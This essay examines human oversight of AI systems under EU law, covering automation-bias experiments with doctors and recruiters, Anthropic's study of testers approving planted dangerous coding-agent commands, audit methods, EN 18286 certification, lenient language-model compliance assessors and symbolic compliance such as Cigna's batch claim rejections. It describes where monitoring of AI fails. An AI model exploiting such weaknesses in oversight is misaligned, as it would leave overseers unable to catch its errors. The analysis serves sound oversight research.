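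Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third worked alone, a third received recommendations from the fair model, and a third received them from the generic model, which favoured men and Germans. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. They tended to favour women without AI, showed no such tendency with the fair model, and discriminated against women with the generic model. The researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, so the result gives little support to the idea that a warning is enough. This is directly relevant to Article 14's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias.

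The professionals did not simply follow the software's recommendations either. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more if they had always followed it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The override rate for pairs two steps apart would have been around 45%, which looks like vigorous oversight, but the model's bias still affected whom people chose.

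The experiment took place online, with a few euros at stake and six facts about each applicant, although the EDPS calls it a field experiment. In real recruitment, people can ask questions and have to work with the person they hire. Explaining their intentions in follow-up interviews, which had only 13 participants, the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. An employer that wants reviewers to prevent discrimination should probably tell them that doing so is part of the job.

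Even trained reviewers can be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

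The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot establish whether the doctors given partly bad advice would have done better alone. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors given only sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the misled doctors were right in about 62% of the three cases with bad advice. Trained doctors with time to think may therefore have resisted more than half of the bad advice, which is much better than rubber-stamping but still leaves many patients with the wrong diagnosis.

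Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

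Whether explanations help reviewers spot such errors depends on the kind of explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each assess 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

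Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI. Neither of the other formats made a statistically significant difference. The list resembles how doctors usually set out possible diagnoses, but when its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists who saw it gave that same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% in the group that saw step-by-step reasoning.

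Some of the reasoning format's advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but when it produced a list, its first answer was right in only 65%. Spitzer and colleagues found that the reasoning format still outperformed the other two in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference. But they found no significant benefit when they compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Reading the reasoning may help a radiologist find the flaw in it, but how much it helps remains unclear from this study.

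The clearest success came from changing what reviewers saw on screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

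The rating showed the doctors where to look, which is the cue busy reviewers most often lack. But it came from the average judgement of three other AI models, so the doctors did better partly because more software was checking the first system. If all four models made the same mistake, the rating could be green for a wrong diagnosis. The trial also introduced both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects.

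Another approach reduces what the person has to decide. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of answers with a known probability of containing the right one. If the set contains one answer, the system decides, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this produced better decisions than letting people choose freely. The person loses some power to intervene because she can't pick an answer outside the set, but she can focus on the cases where the system can't narrow the answer to one.

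### Supervising coding agents

Experiments last an hour or two, but an overseer may do the same work every day for years. The best data on everyday supervision now comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. In the manual setting, the agent needs the developer's approval before it acts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't establish this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

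Anthropic therefore also tested reviewers with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

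Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment and might have taken more care if their own code had been at risk. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rates for the experiment, and without them readers can't judge whether a review does more good than harm. But the decline within a session is hard to attribute to the artificial setting alone, and it is what one would expect from a person who has just approved fifty harmless requests.

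People look more critically at larger decisions. When the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39% of the plans. Some of those rejections surely reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Even so, people seem to think more about one important request than about a hundred routine ones, so an organisation could ask its reviewers fewer, more important questions.

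Many users stop approving each step as they gain experience. Citing an earlier Anthropic study, The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run with automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News adds that the share passes 40% after about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may be letting the work proceed and stepping in when something looks wrong. They may also be setting harder tasks that go wrong more often. An interruption rate has the same weakness as an override rate, since it includes needless interruptions and omits those that should have happened.

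### The EDPS's twelve assumptions

In September 2025, the EDPS listed twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken or too optimistic. Two are about the system, seven are about how people and systems interact, and three are about the people.

| Assumption | The EDPS's objection |
|---|---|
| The system will run only in the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary, as when bright sky hid a white lorry from a car's sensors |
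| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise that a case is unusual |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Suggestions shape which options people consider |
| With a human supervisor, there is no automated decision | A person who accepts an output because a machine produced it adds little |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if an override proves wrong |
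| People and machines work better together | The combination can be slow, biased and inflexible at once |
| Reviewers have suitable means to override | The screen may reveal a problem too late or make it hard to act |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | A simple explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive |
| Oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings | Subtle errors escape even well-trained people |
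| Reviewers know what to do | Many have no clear instructions on when to intervene |
| Reviewers are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency |
| Reviewers have fitting intentions | Targets may reward speed over accuracy |

The EDPS supports most of these objections with a single case each. One case can disprove a claim that something always holds, but an employer can't learn from it how often the problem occurs. For example, the entry on explanations rests on an experiment with 220 clinicians, who chose worse antidepressant treatments when wrong advice came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Later in the same paper, the EDPS recommends that systems explain their decisions, and cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance. Together with the radiologists' results, this suggests that an organisation has to test its particular explanation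 on its own reviewers.

The EDPS illustrates the last row with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff understood enough to override the notices and in theory could, so more knowledge or a better override button would have changed little. But management set targets for the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

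Several of the recommended measures address such pressures. Organisations should give reviewers secure jobs and enough time, protect those who override the system from reprisals, and look for the causes of a failure before blaming the reviewer. Training should include examples of the system's actual mistakes. Where time allows, reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the system's output, so that anyone can compare the two later. The EDPS also suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is making the decisions and organise oversight accordingly. This advice would apply to many of the British employers who believed that their hiring tools only supported decisions.

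For work in which errors are rare, the EDPS recommends checks on the reviewer's attention. In X-ray screening, for example, software inserts pictures of fictional threats into the scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the operator whether she found them. Spain's AESIA confines planted errors to test environments because a wrong dose of insulin could hurt someone. A fictional knife in a scan poses no such risk, nor would a fictional applicant in a recruitment system, provided that the software removes the applicant before interview invitations go out. Planting errors in live work avoids the extra care people take when they know they are being tested, and it lets organisations measure the detection rate each month.

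Where an organisation can review only a sample of cases, the EDPS recommends sampling more heavily from those where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Above all, it doesn't want oversight to excuse a bad system. It would reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, even with human oversight.

### Does Green's conclusion follow?

Green argues that people review AI systems poorly, so rules that require human oversight lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Green concludes that institutions should prove that oversight works before they rely on it.

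The newer experiments only partly support the opening step. Testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in one setting, while trained doctors may have resisted well over half of the bad advice in another. Sterz and colleagues, writing before most of these results, described the evidence as mixed and cited cases in which operators found a system's errors. It is fair to conclude that people often review poorly under the conditions they are given, but not that they are incapable of reviewing.

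Human review makes an AI system seem legitimate only if somebody trusts the reviewer to catch its errors. If a hospital knew that its doctors caught 40% of a system's errors, it could account for the other 60% when deciding whether to buy the system. The harm occurs when the hospital or the public assumes that the doctors will catch nearly all of them. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

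Cases like this make the effect believable, and the law adds an incentive, since a decision with meaningful human involvement is exempt from the restrictions on automated ones. But this is the weakest part of the argument, because none of the experiments measured whether organisations buy worse systems or test them less when they know a person will be checking. Researchers could test this by asking comparable purchasing committees to assess the same tool with and without a promised human review.

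The usual reply to Green is that reviewers perform poorly because they work under poor conditions. The traffic lights improved doctors' scores, and step-by-step reasoning may also help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies research on job design to the four conditions and suggests that more satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The testers' decline after fifty requests suggests that workload matters too.

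The reply is largely right, and it strengthens Green's conclusion. An institution could skip testing human review only if review always failed or always worked. Because the result depends on the screen, the workload and the reviewer, an institution that promises effective oversight is making a claim about its own arrangements, which experiments done elsewhere cannot establish.

Proof can take a lot of reviewing time, however. In the bank's example, a test with 50 planted errors and 950 correct outputs would take the reviewer 50 hours at three minutes a case. It would put her detection rate between about 26% and 54% and her false-alarm rate between about 2% and 4%, which isn't precise enough to be sure that she does more harm than good. A longer test is feasible for a large bank but not for a housing association with two clerks, although the association could pool results with others that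 use the same software under a similar workload. Even a small test would expose a reviewer who misses 45 planted errors out of 50.

Reducing errors is not the only reason to want a human reviewer. A rejected tenant may want someone who can listen to her and who has to answer for the decision. Those are good reasons to employ a person, but they do not show that the person makes the system safer. An institution that claims this should still have to provide evidence.

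If the test goes badly, the institution can reduce the workload, change the screen or send reviewers only the doubtful cases, and then test again. If nothing works, removing the reviewer and keeping the software would cut the bank's errors from 59 to 50. The bank would then have to comply fully with the rules on automated decisions, and justify the 50 errors without being able to say that a person had checked the decisions.

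## What auditors check, and what an audit can show

A bank can learn from testing its own reviewers, but a regulator or a rejected customer has little reason to trust the results. An auditor can check more independently whether an oversight procedure exists, whether staff follow it, and whether it works. These are separate questions, and a finding that oversight is "adequate" could refer to any of them.

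One duty in Article 14 of the AI Act illustrates the wide gap between what auditors check and what an audit can show. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. For example, an employer might use a CV-sorting tool and tell a recruiter to check the applications the tool rejects.

| Audit question | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the procedure exist? | Written instructions, a working override button, a job description that gives the recruiter authority | Whether she ever uses the button |
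| Do staff follow it? | Logs of which applications she opened, for how long, and what she changed | Whether her changes were right |
| Does it work? | Her results on a mixture of planted errors and correct outputs | Whether other staff, workloads or kinds of error would give the same result |

Auditors can check whether a procedure exists, whether people follow it, and whether it catches errors. A procedure can pass one of these checks and fail the next. The British manager who glanced at the candidates marked red had a procedure but didn't follow it, while Anthropic's testers followed theirs and still approved most of the dangerous commands. Conversely, a caseworker at a small charity might catch most of a system's errors without any written procedure, and an auditor who looked only at the paperwork would fail her.

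Under the AI Act, it is especially hard to check whether human oversight is effective, because the provider must assess a system before it goes on the market. At that point, the people who will oversee it work for customers the provider may not have found yet. An assessor could test the screen and override button with stand-ins, but that would reveal little about a recruiter with 2,000 applications to review by Friday. Only her employer, the deployer, can arrange to test her, but the Act makes conformity assessment the provider's duty.

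### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, describes a range of audit methods. One extreme is a checklist based on Article 14, which might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but an employer could satisfy every item with a reviewer who catches nothing. The other extreme is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

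An experiment can show that oversight works and compare two designs, such as different ways of explaining a score. But it requires people trained in user studies, and the result may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat it, since a software update or a new recruiter could change the result.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give clear enough results. That would save money, but a checklist is most misleading when every box is ticked and the reviewer approves everything. The result then looks clear, so auditors wouldn't run an experiment. Better reasons to run one would be the harm a missed error could do, or a suspicious log, such as one with no overrides in a year.

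They also warn about audits that rely on justifications made up afterwards. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company can defend whatever it built as the best possible option. It can present a low override rate as proof of an accurate tool and a high one as proof of vigilant reviewers. One safeguard is to write down, before the test, what result would count as failure. For example, an employer that committed in January to catching 70% of planted errors can't claim in June that its target was 50%.

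### Twenty planted errors or a hundred

Suppose an auditor adds 20 wrongly rejected applicants to the recruiter's files and the recruiter catches 16 of them, or 80%. With so few errors, luck could account for much of that result. The 95% interval for her true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. A reviewer whose true rate was 56% would catch 16 or more only about once in forty such tests, and one whose true rate was 94% would catch 16 or fewer about as rarely. If the auditor adds 100 errors and the recruiter catches 80, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

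The auditor can then compare the interval with a pass mark. The test shows that she meets the mark if the whole interval lies above it, and that she doesn't if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

| Pass mark | 16 of 20 caught | 80 of 100 caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Met | Met |
| 70% | Unsettled | Met |
| 80% | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| 90% | Unsettled | Not met |

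An auditor could certify from the small test that the recruiter catches more than half of errors like these, and from the large test that she catches more than 70%. Neither test would be enough to certify 80%, even though she scored exactly that in both. If the recruiter still caught 80%, the auditor would need roughly 300 planted errors to certify 75%.

When an audit's result is inconclusive, someone has to decide whether it counts as a pass or a failure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. If the presumption is that oversight doesn't work, an inconclusive result is a failure, and the company has a reason to pay for a bigger test. The same result is a pass if oversight is presumed to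 work, so the company does best with a small test. Under that presumption, with a pass mark of 90%, a company would pass with 16 out of 20 but fail with 80 out of 100, because both scores are 80% but only the larger test is strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 90%. A law that set the pass mark without assigning the burden of proof would therefore reward companies for testing as little as possible.

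Article 14 doesn't say how many errors human overseers may miss. The company shouldn't set that limit itself, and an auditor it pays is not much better placed to do so. The tolerable number depends on the harm the errors cause, and missing an insulin overdose is far worse than missing an applicant wrongly denied an interview. A legislator or regulator should set the limit, because doing so means judging risks to other people. A standards committee could set one for a single kind of product, but the draft European standard on oversight covers every sector, and no single figure would suit them all. The standard could at least require providers to state a figure in advance and justify it.

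The intervals also rest on assumptions that an auditor would have to check. They are calculated as if every planted error were an independent trial, so if five recruiters each review 20 errors and one recruiter catches almost none, the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals show. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and a company that writes its own will be tempted to make them easy to catch.

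The auditor also has to mix in correct outputs, as in the bank's test, which makes the test longer. If 5% of the files contain a planted error and each file takes three minutes to review, the recruiter needs 20 hours to get through 20 errors and 100 hours to get through 100. Planting errors in half the files would be quicker, but the recruiter would soon expect them. Software such as Spain's forced error mode could generate the errors, but it could not set the pass mark.

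### New York measures results without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to measure what a hiring tool does, which is more than many checklists require. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects from each sex and racial group, called the selection rate, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio." If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.7.

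The customary benchmark in American employment practice is 0.8, but the city doesn't enforce it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) points out that an audit can find a tool outside the acceptable range without anyone having to act. Under this law, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 can keep using the tool.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells both software for these audits and a more extensive auditing product, so the firm would gain if the law required more. Their complaints are still specific enough to judge on their merits. They say the law lets a company use data from any place or period, and they suspect from the population figures in some published audits that the data did not come from New York. They would require data from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant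 to the city.

The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the 2020 census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reproduce, eight combinations of race and sex each make up less than 2% of the city's population. Together these groups include about 346,000 people, or 5% of New Yorkers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exclusion because these groups are often the most vulnerable to bias.

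But a ratio for a very small group means little. American Indian and Alaska Native women are 0.11% of the city's population, so 2,000 applicants who mirrored the city would include about two of them. If the tool rejected both, their impact ratio would be zero, and nobody could tell whether bias or chance was responsible. Publishing the raw counts would be more useful, because researchers could add them up across employers.

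Even a perfect ratio doesn't show that a tool selects applicants on their qualifications. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note, the audit can show who got a high ranking but not who received a job offer. New York's audits measure results, but they provide no evidence about human oversight because they don't test whether the recruiter corrects a biased ranking or spoils a fair one.

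### "Diligent" according to whom?

Auditors must deal with open-ended terms more directly under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Very large platforms and search engines must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks and handle reports of illegal content in a "diligent" way. They must also commission an independent audit of their compliance every year. Cen and Alur add that a platform assesses its own systemic risks, that it can't keep the same auditor for more than ten consecutive years, and that non-compliance can cost it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

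Nobody can test "diligent" without an operational definition, and the platform will usually need one before the audit because its moderators need a standard to work to. Suppose a platform aims to decide every report within 48 hours and does so in 97% of cases. An auditor who adopts that target can certify that staff follow the platform's procedure, but the audit would not show whether 48 hours is diligent when a report concerns a death threat.

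The auditor could write a definition instead, so the platform could fail even if it met its own targets. But two platforms with identical practices might then get different verdicts, and since each platform hires its own auditor, it could look for one whose definitions are easy to meet. To interpret a verdict of "compliant", a reader needs to know which definition the auditor used and who wrote it. Cen and Alur's method doesn't solve this problem, because they assume that somebody has already decided what an audit should test for.

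### What an EN 18286 certificate shows

Many companies will want a certificate to show customers. EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines the provider uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. The standard took effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

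The one certain effect of EN 18286 is that a provider following it now has a presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article on quality management. The presumption does not cover Article 14, though the standards bodies' announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), claims that "This standard changes everything." Even for Article 17, the European Commission's endorsement rests on "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty" that the standard meets the legal requirements, according to its *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*.

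Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, are more careful than the standards bodies. They work for BSI, which publishes standards and certifies companies. In their slides, they call the management system "the auditable object" and explain that EN 18286 is not a procedure for assessing a product. They contrast it with ISO/IEC 42001, under which an auditor asks whether an organisation governs AI responsibly. Under EN 18286, the auditor also needs evidence about each AI system on the provider's list, which is an improvement for buyers of those systems.

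Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can do their own conformity assessment, and deployers don't need one at all. The slides wrongly tell companies that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment, a point that matters to BSI's business.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, excerpted at length in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers human oversight indirectly, as one of seven essential requirements that the provider must plan to meet. The provider may follow a standard cited in the Official Journal, another standard, or its own technical solution. An auditor can check that the provider chose an approach, documented it and carried it out. From these checks, the auditor can answer the questions about existence and use, at least for the records sampled.

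Whether oversight counts as effective depends largely on the provider's own plans. The draft defines effectiveness as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". If a provider plans to give every customer a training video about automation bias, and does so, it has been effective under this definition, even if the customers' staff still miss every error. If it plans for trained overseers to catch 80% of planted errors, the same definition becomes demanding. The draft mentions tests in real-world conditions only in a note on what verification "can include", so a provider could apparently leave them out.

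A certificate may mean even less for a company with no high-risk systems. The standard equates quality with meeting legal requirements, and most of the relevant requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Naderi and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the clauses have no content for such a company, and warn that without clear declarations the certified "quality" is nearly meaningless. A customer should therefore ask which systems the certificate covers and what results the provider planned for them.

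### Language models as assessors

Reading this documentation is expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a compliance assessment under the AI Act can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system, and tests whether language models could do the reading.

A model first wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, such as exam proctoring and credit scoring software. The researchers steered two thirds of the excerpts towards a breach of one of five articles, including Article 14. Six people with legal training, some of them still students, rated from 1 to 5 how likely each system was to comply, with three of them rating each excerpt. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts.

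Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the median human rating, differing by more than one point on only 7 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The human raters agreed with one another less, scoring 0.651 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring excerpt, two raters gave the highest possible score and the third gave the lowest.

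The two measures are different, so this doesn't make the model a better judge than the lawyers. The median of three ratings is steadier than any one person's rating, which makes it easier to agree with. The tested models date from 2025, and current ones may well come closer to the median, but a higher score would show only that they predict these six people's ratings more accurately.

Some of the models were also too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the excerpts above the human median and only 1.7% below it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but matched the human ratings less well on the other measures. A lenient assessor is a bigger problem than an erratic one, because companies that can choose their assessor will soon find out which model approves the most. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation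 to get better ratings from the model.

The test covered only documentation, which is often most of what a real assessment covers. The compliance professionals whom Marino and colleagues interviewed said documentation matters most to them, though they also described long exchanges with legal and technical staff. A model can detect from a document that a provider claims to have built a stop button, and perhaps that the description is inconsistent, but not whether anyone presses the button in time. If models make it very cheap to check that oversight measures exist, auditors could use the money saved to watch reviewers at work, but their clients would have to agree to pay for it.

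### What auditors ask for

Auditors mostly work from data supplied by the company they are auditing. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that organisations which seek audits today are strongly committed to compliance, but still want a safeguard that makes dishonest reporting difficult. They propose that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and re-examine them in full, running each system alongside its developers and auditors to verify the data. The New York Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies as the city and found far more potential problems, so re-examining audited systems would probably be worth the cost. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also want policymakers to choose and enforce the metrics, instead of letting each auditor decide what is acceptable.

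The computer scientists Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to send a system their own queries and observe its answers, without seeing how it works inside. An auditor could then submit the same CV to a hiring system under two names and compare the scores, which would reveal some kinds of bias without relying on the employer's records. The company would keep its code secret, and the auditor could run the test before the system went into use. Some audits need further access, because queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

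To test human oversight, an auditor would need access to the reviewers, permission to plant errors in their ordinary work on undisclosed days, and a list of correct answers not written by the company. Staff may reasonably object to secret tests if they could lose their jobs over a bad result. The employer could tell them in advance that such tests happen, keep the dates secret, and give the auditor only combined results for the team.

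## Symbolic compliance: when procedures stand in for results

Symbolic compliance means policies, roles and paperwork that show attention to a law without achieving its purpose. An employer that refuses to let anyone test its reviewers can still show an inspector an oversight policy, a job description and a certificate. The inspector can't tell from these documents whether the reviewers work carefully or do nothing at all.

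Suppose a law requires a doctor to review each health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. An insurer that knowingly lets its software reject claims without this review is openly breaking the law. If it wrongly believes that the law covers only hospital bills, and leaves dental claims to the software, it has made an honest mistake. If its doctors spend ten minutes on every file and still reject claims they should have approved, it has complied in good faith but reached the wrong result. If they sign the rejections without opening the files, the compliance is symbolic, because no doctor has made a medical judgement about the claims.

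Good-faith failure and symbolic compliance look alike from outside, since each combines a proper procedure with poor results. An organisation's response to bad news distinguishes them better than its motives do, because people who run an empty procedure often believe in it. An insurer that learns from appeals that its doctors are missing errors, and gives them more time, is still trying to comply. If it receives the same figures every year and changes nothing, its procedure has become symbolic, even if it was adopted in good faith.

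### Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which prohibited discrimination at work without saying much about what an employer had to do. She called her theory "legal endogeneity", meaning that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it regulates. Edelman (2016) set it out in full in *Working Law*. It has five premises:

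1. The law is ambiguous about what compliance requires.
2. Organisations respond with visible structures, such as an equal opportunity office.
3. Compliance professionals spread these structures from one organisation to the next.
4. Regulators and courts take the structures as evidence of compliance.
5. The law comes to mean what organisations already do.

Edelman's best example is internal complaints procedures. In a 1999 article, she, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger described how employers read in personnel journals that such a procedure would protect them in court, though judges had given them little reason to think so. Employers adopted the procedures, and judges later began to give employers credit for having them. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made the idea part of the law on harassment by supervisors. If the harassment did not lead to a dismissal or something similar, an employer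 can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had measures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. They did so most often when the plaintiffs had little power. The opinions can't show how many of those employers had in fact discriminated, and some of the procedures presumably worked. Courts also sometimes held employers liable despite their procedures, according to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast on Edelman's research.

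The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the theory to privacy, most fully in *Industry Unbound* (2021). *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises his argument that technology companies have their privacy staff produce extensive documentation but limit their contact with the teams that design products. The staff's work ends up serving the company's interest in collecting data, even if they care a great deal about privacy.

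### Ethics teams without a product

AI regulation is ambiguous, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires "effective" oversight but gives no measure of it. Many large companies also have visible structures, such as published AI principles and people hired to apply them. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 of these people, from eight American technology companies, between February and July 2023.

One of them described a team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so it had to find products to work on. Others depended on friendly contacts to learn what the product teams were planning. No rule obliged product teams to cooperate, and those that did were often the ones whose members already cared about fairness, so the products most in need of review may well have got the least. Five of the 26 worked on AI ethics as contractors or volunteers, some in essential roles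 that their company had not properly funded.

The staff had some success getting procedures adopted, including checks before a release, documentation requirements and reusable software tools. Changing the products was much harder, because the staff had no authority over them and the harms they warned about were often speculative. Arguing that a regulator might object or that the change would improve the product's quality helped. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", because concerns that fit neither argument tend to go unaddressed. An ethics team could probably get a company to fix a hiring tool that misclassifies foreign diplomas. It would have a harder time changing a legal tool that sells well and accurately predicts the lowest salary each applicant will accept.

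This supports Edelman's second premise, though the interviews have two weaknesses. The researchers interviewed ethics staff but not the product managers who rejected the staff's advice, and people whose advice is ignored are likely to blame the organisation. The interviews also took place a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, which may since have given ethics staff more leverage.

Edelman's theory is about organisations large enough to have a compliance department, and it fits small companies less well. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American startups. They also found a gap between what companies said in public and what they did every day, but the entrepreneurs were often more careful in private than their marketing suggested. Many disliked the word "AI" as vague but used it because investors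 and clients expected it. Startups typically have no formal arrangements for ethical concerns, so they have few procedures of any kind to show a regulator.

Inside companies, professionals spread procedures. The ethics staff ran workshops and wrote templates, and Ahlawat and colleagues cite earlier research in which such teams added AI checklists to the existing privacy review. Between companies, procedures are spread mostly by consultants, lawyers and certifiers, who earn more when the law looks frightening. In 1992, Edelman, Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger found that American personnel and legal journals had greatly exaggerated the threat of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal. BSI's slides on EN 18286, which overstated who needs an outside assessment, look like a recent example, but one set of slides doesn't prove that companies are copying one another.

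### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

The earlier example of the insurer resembles a real case. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews for certain tests and treatments. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the rejection, usually as part of a batch.

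According to internal records, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

Cigna's own planning figures suggest that a real review of each claim would have cost more than the rejections saved. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to reject about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving roughly $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary rejection, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the company expected to save.

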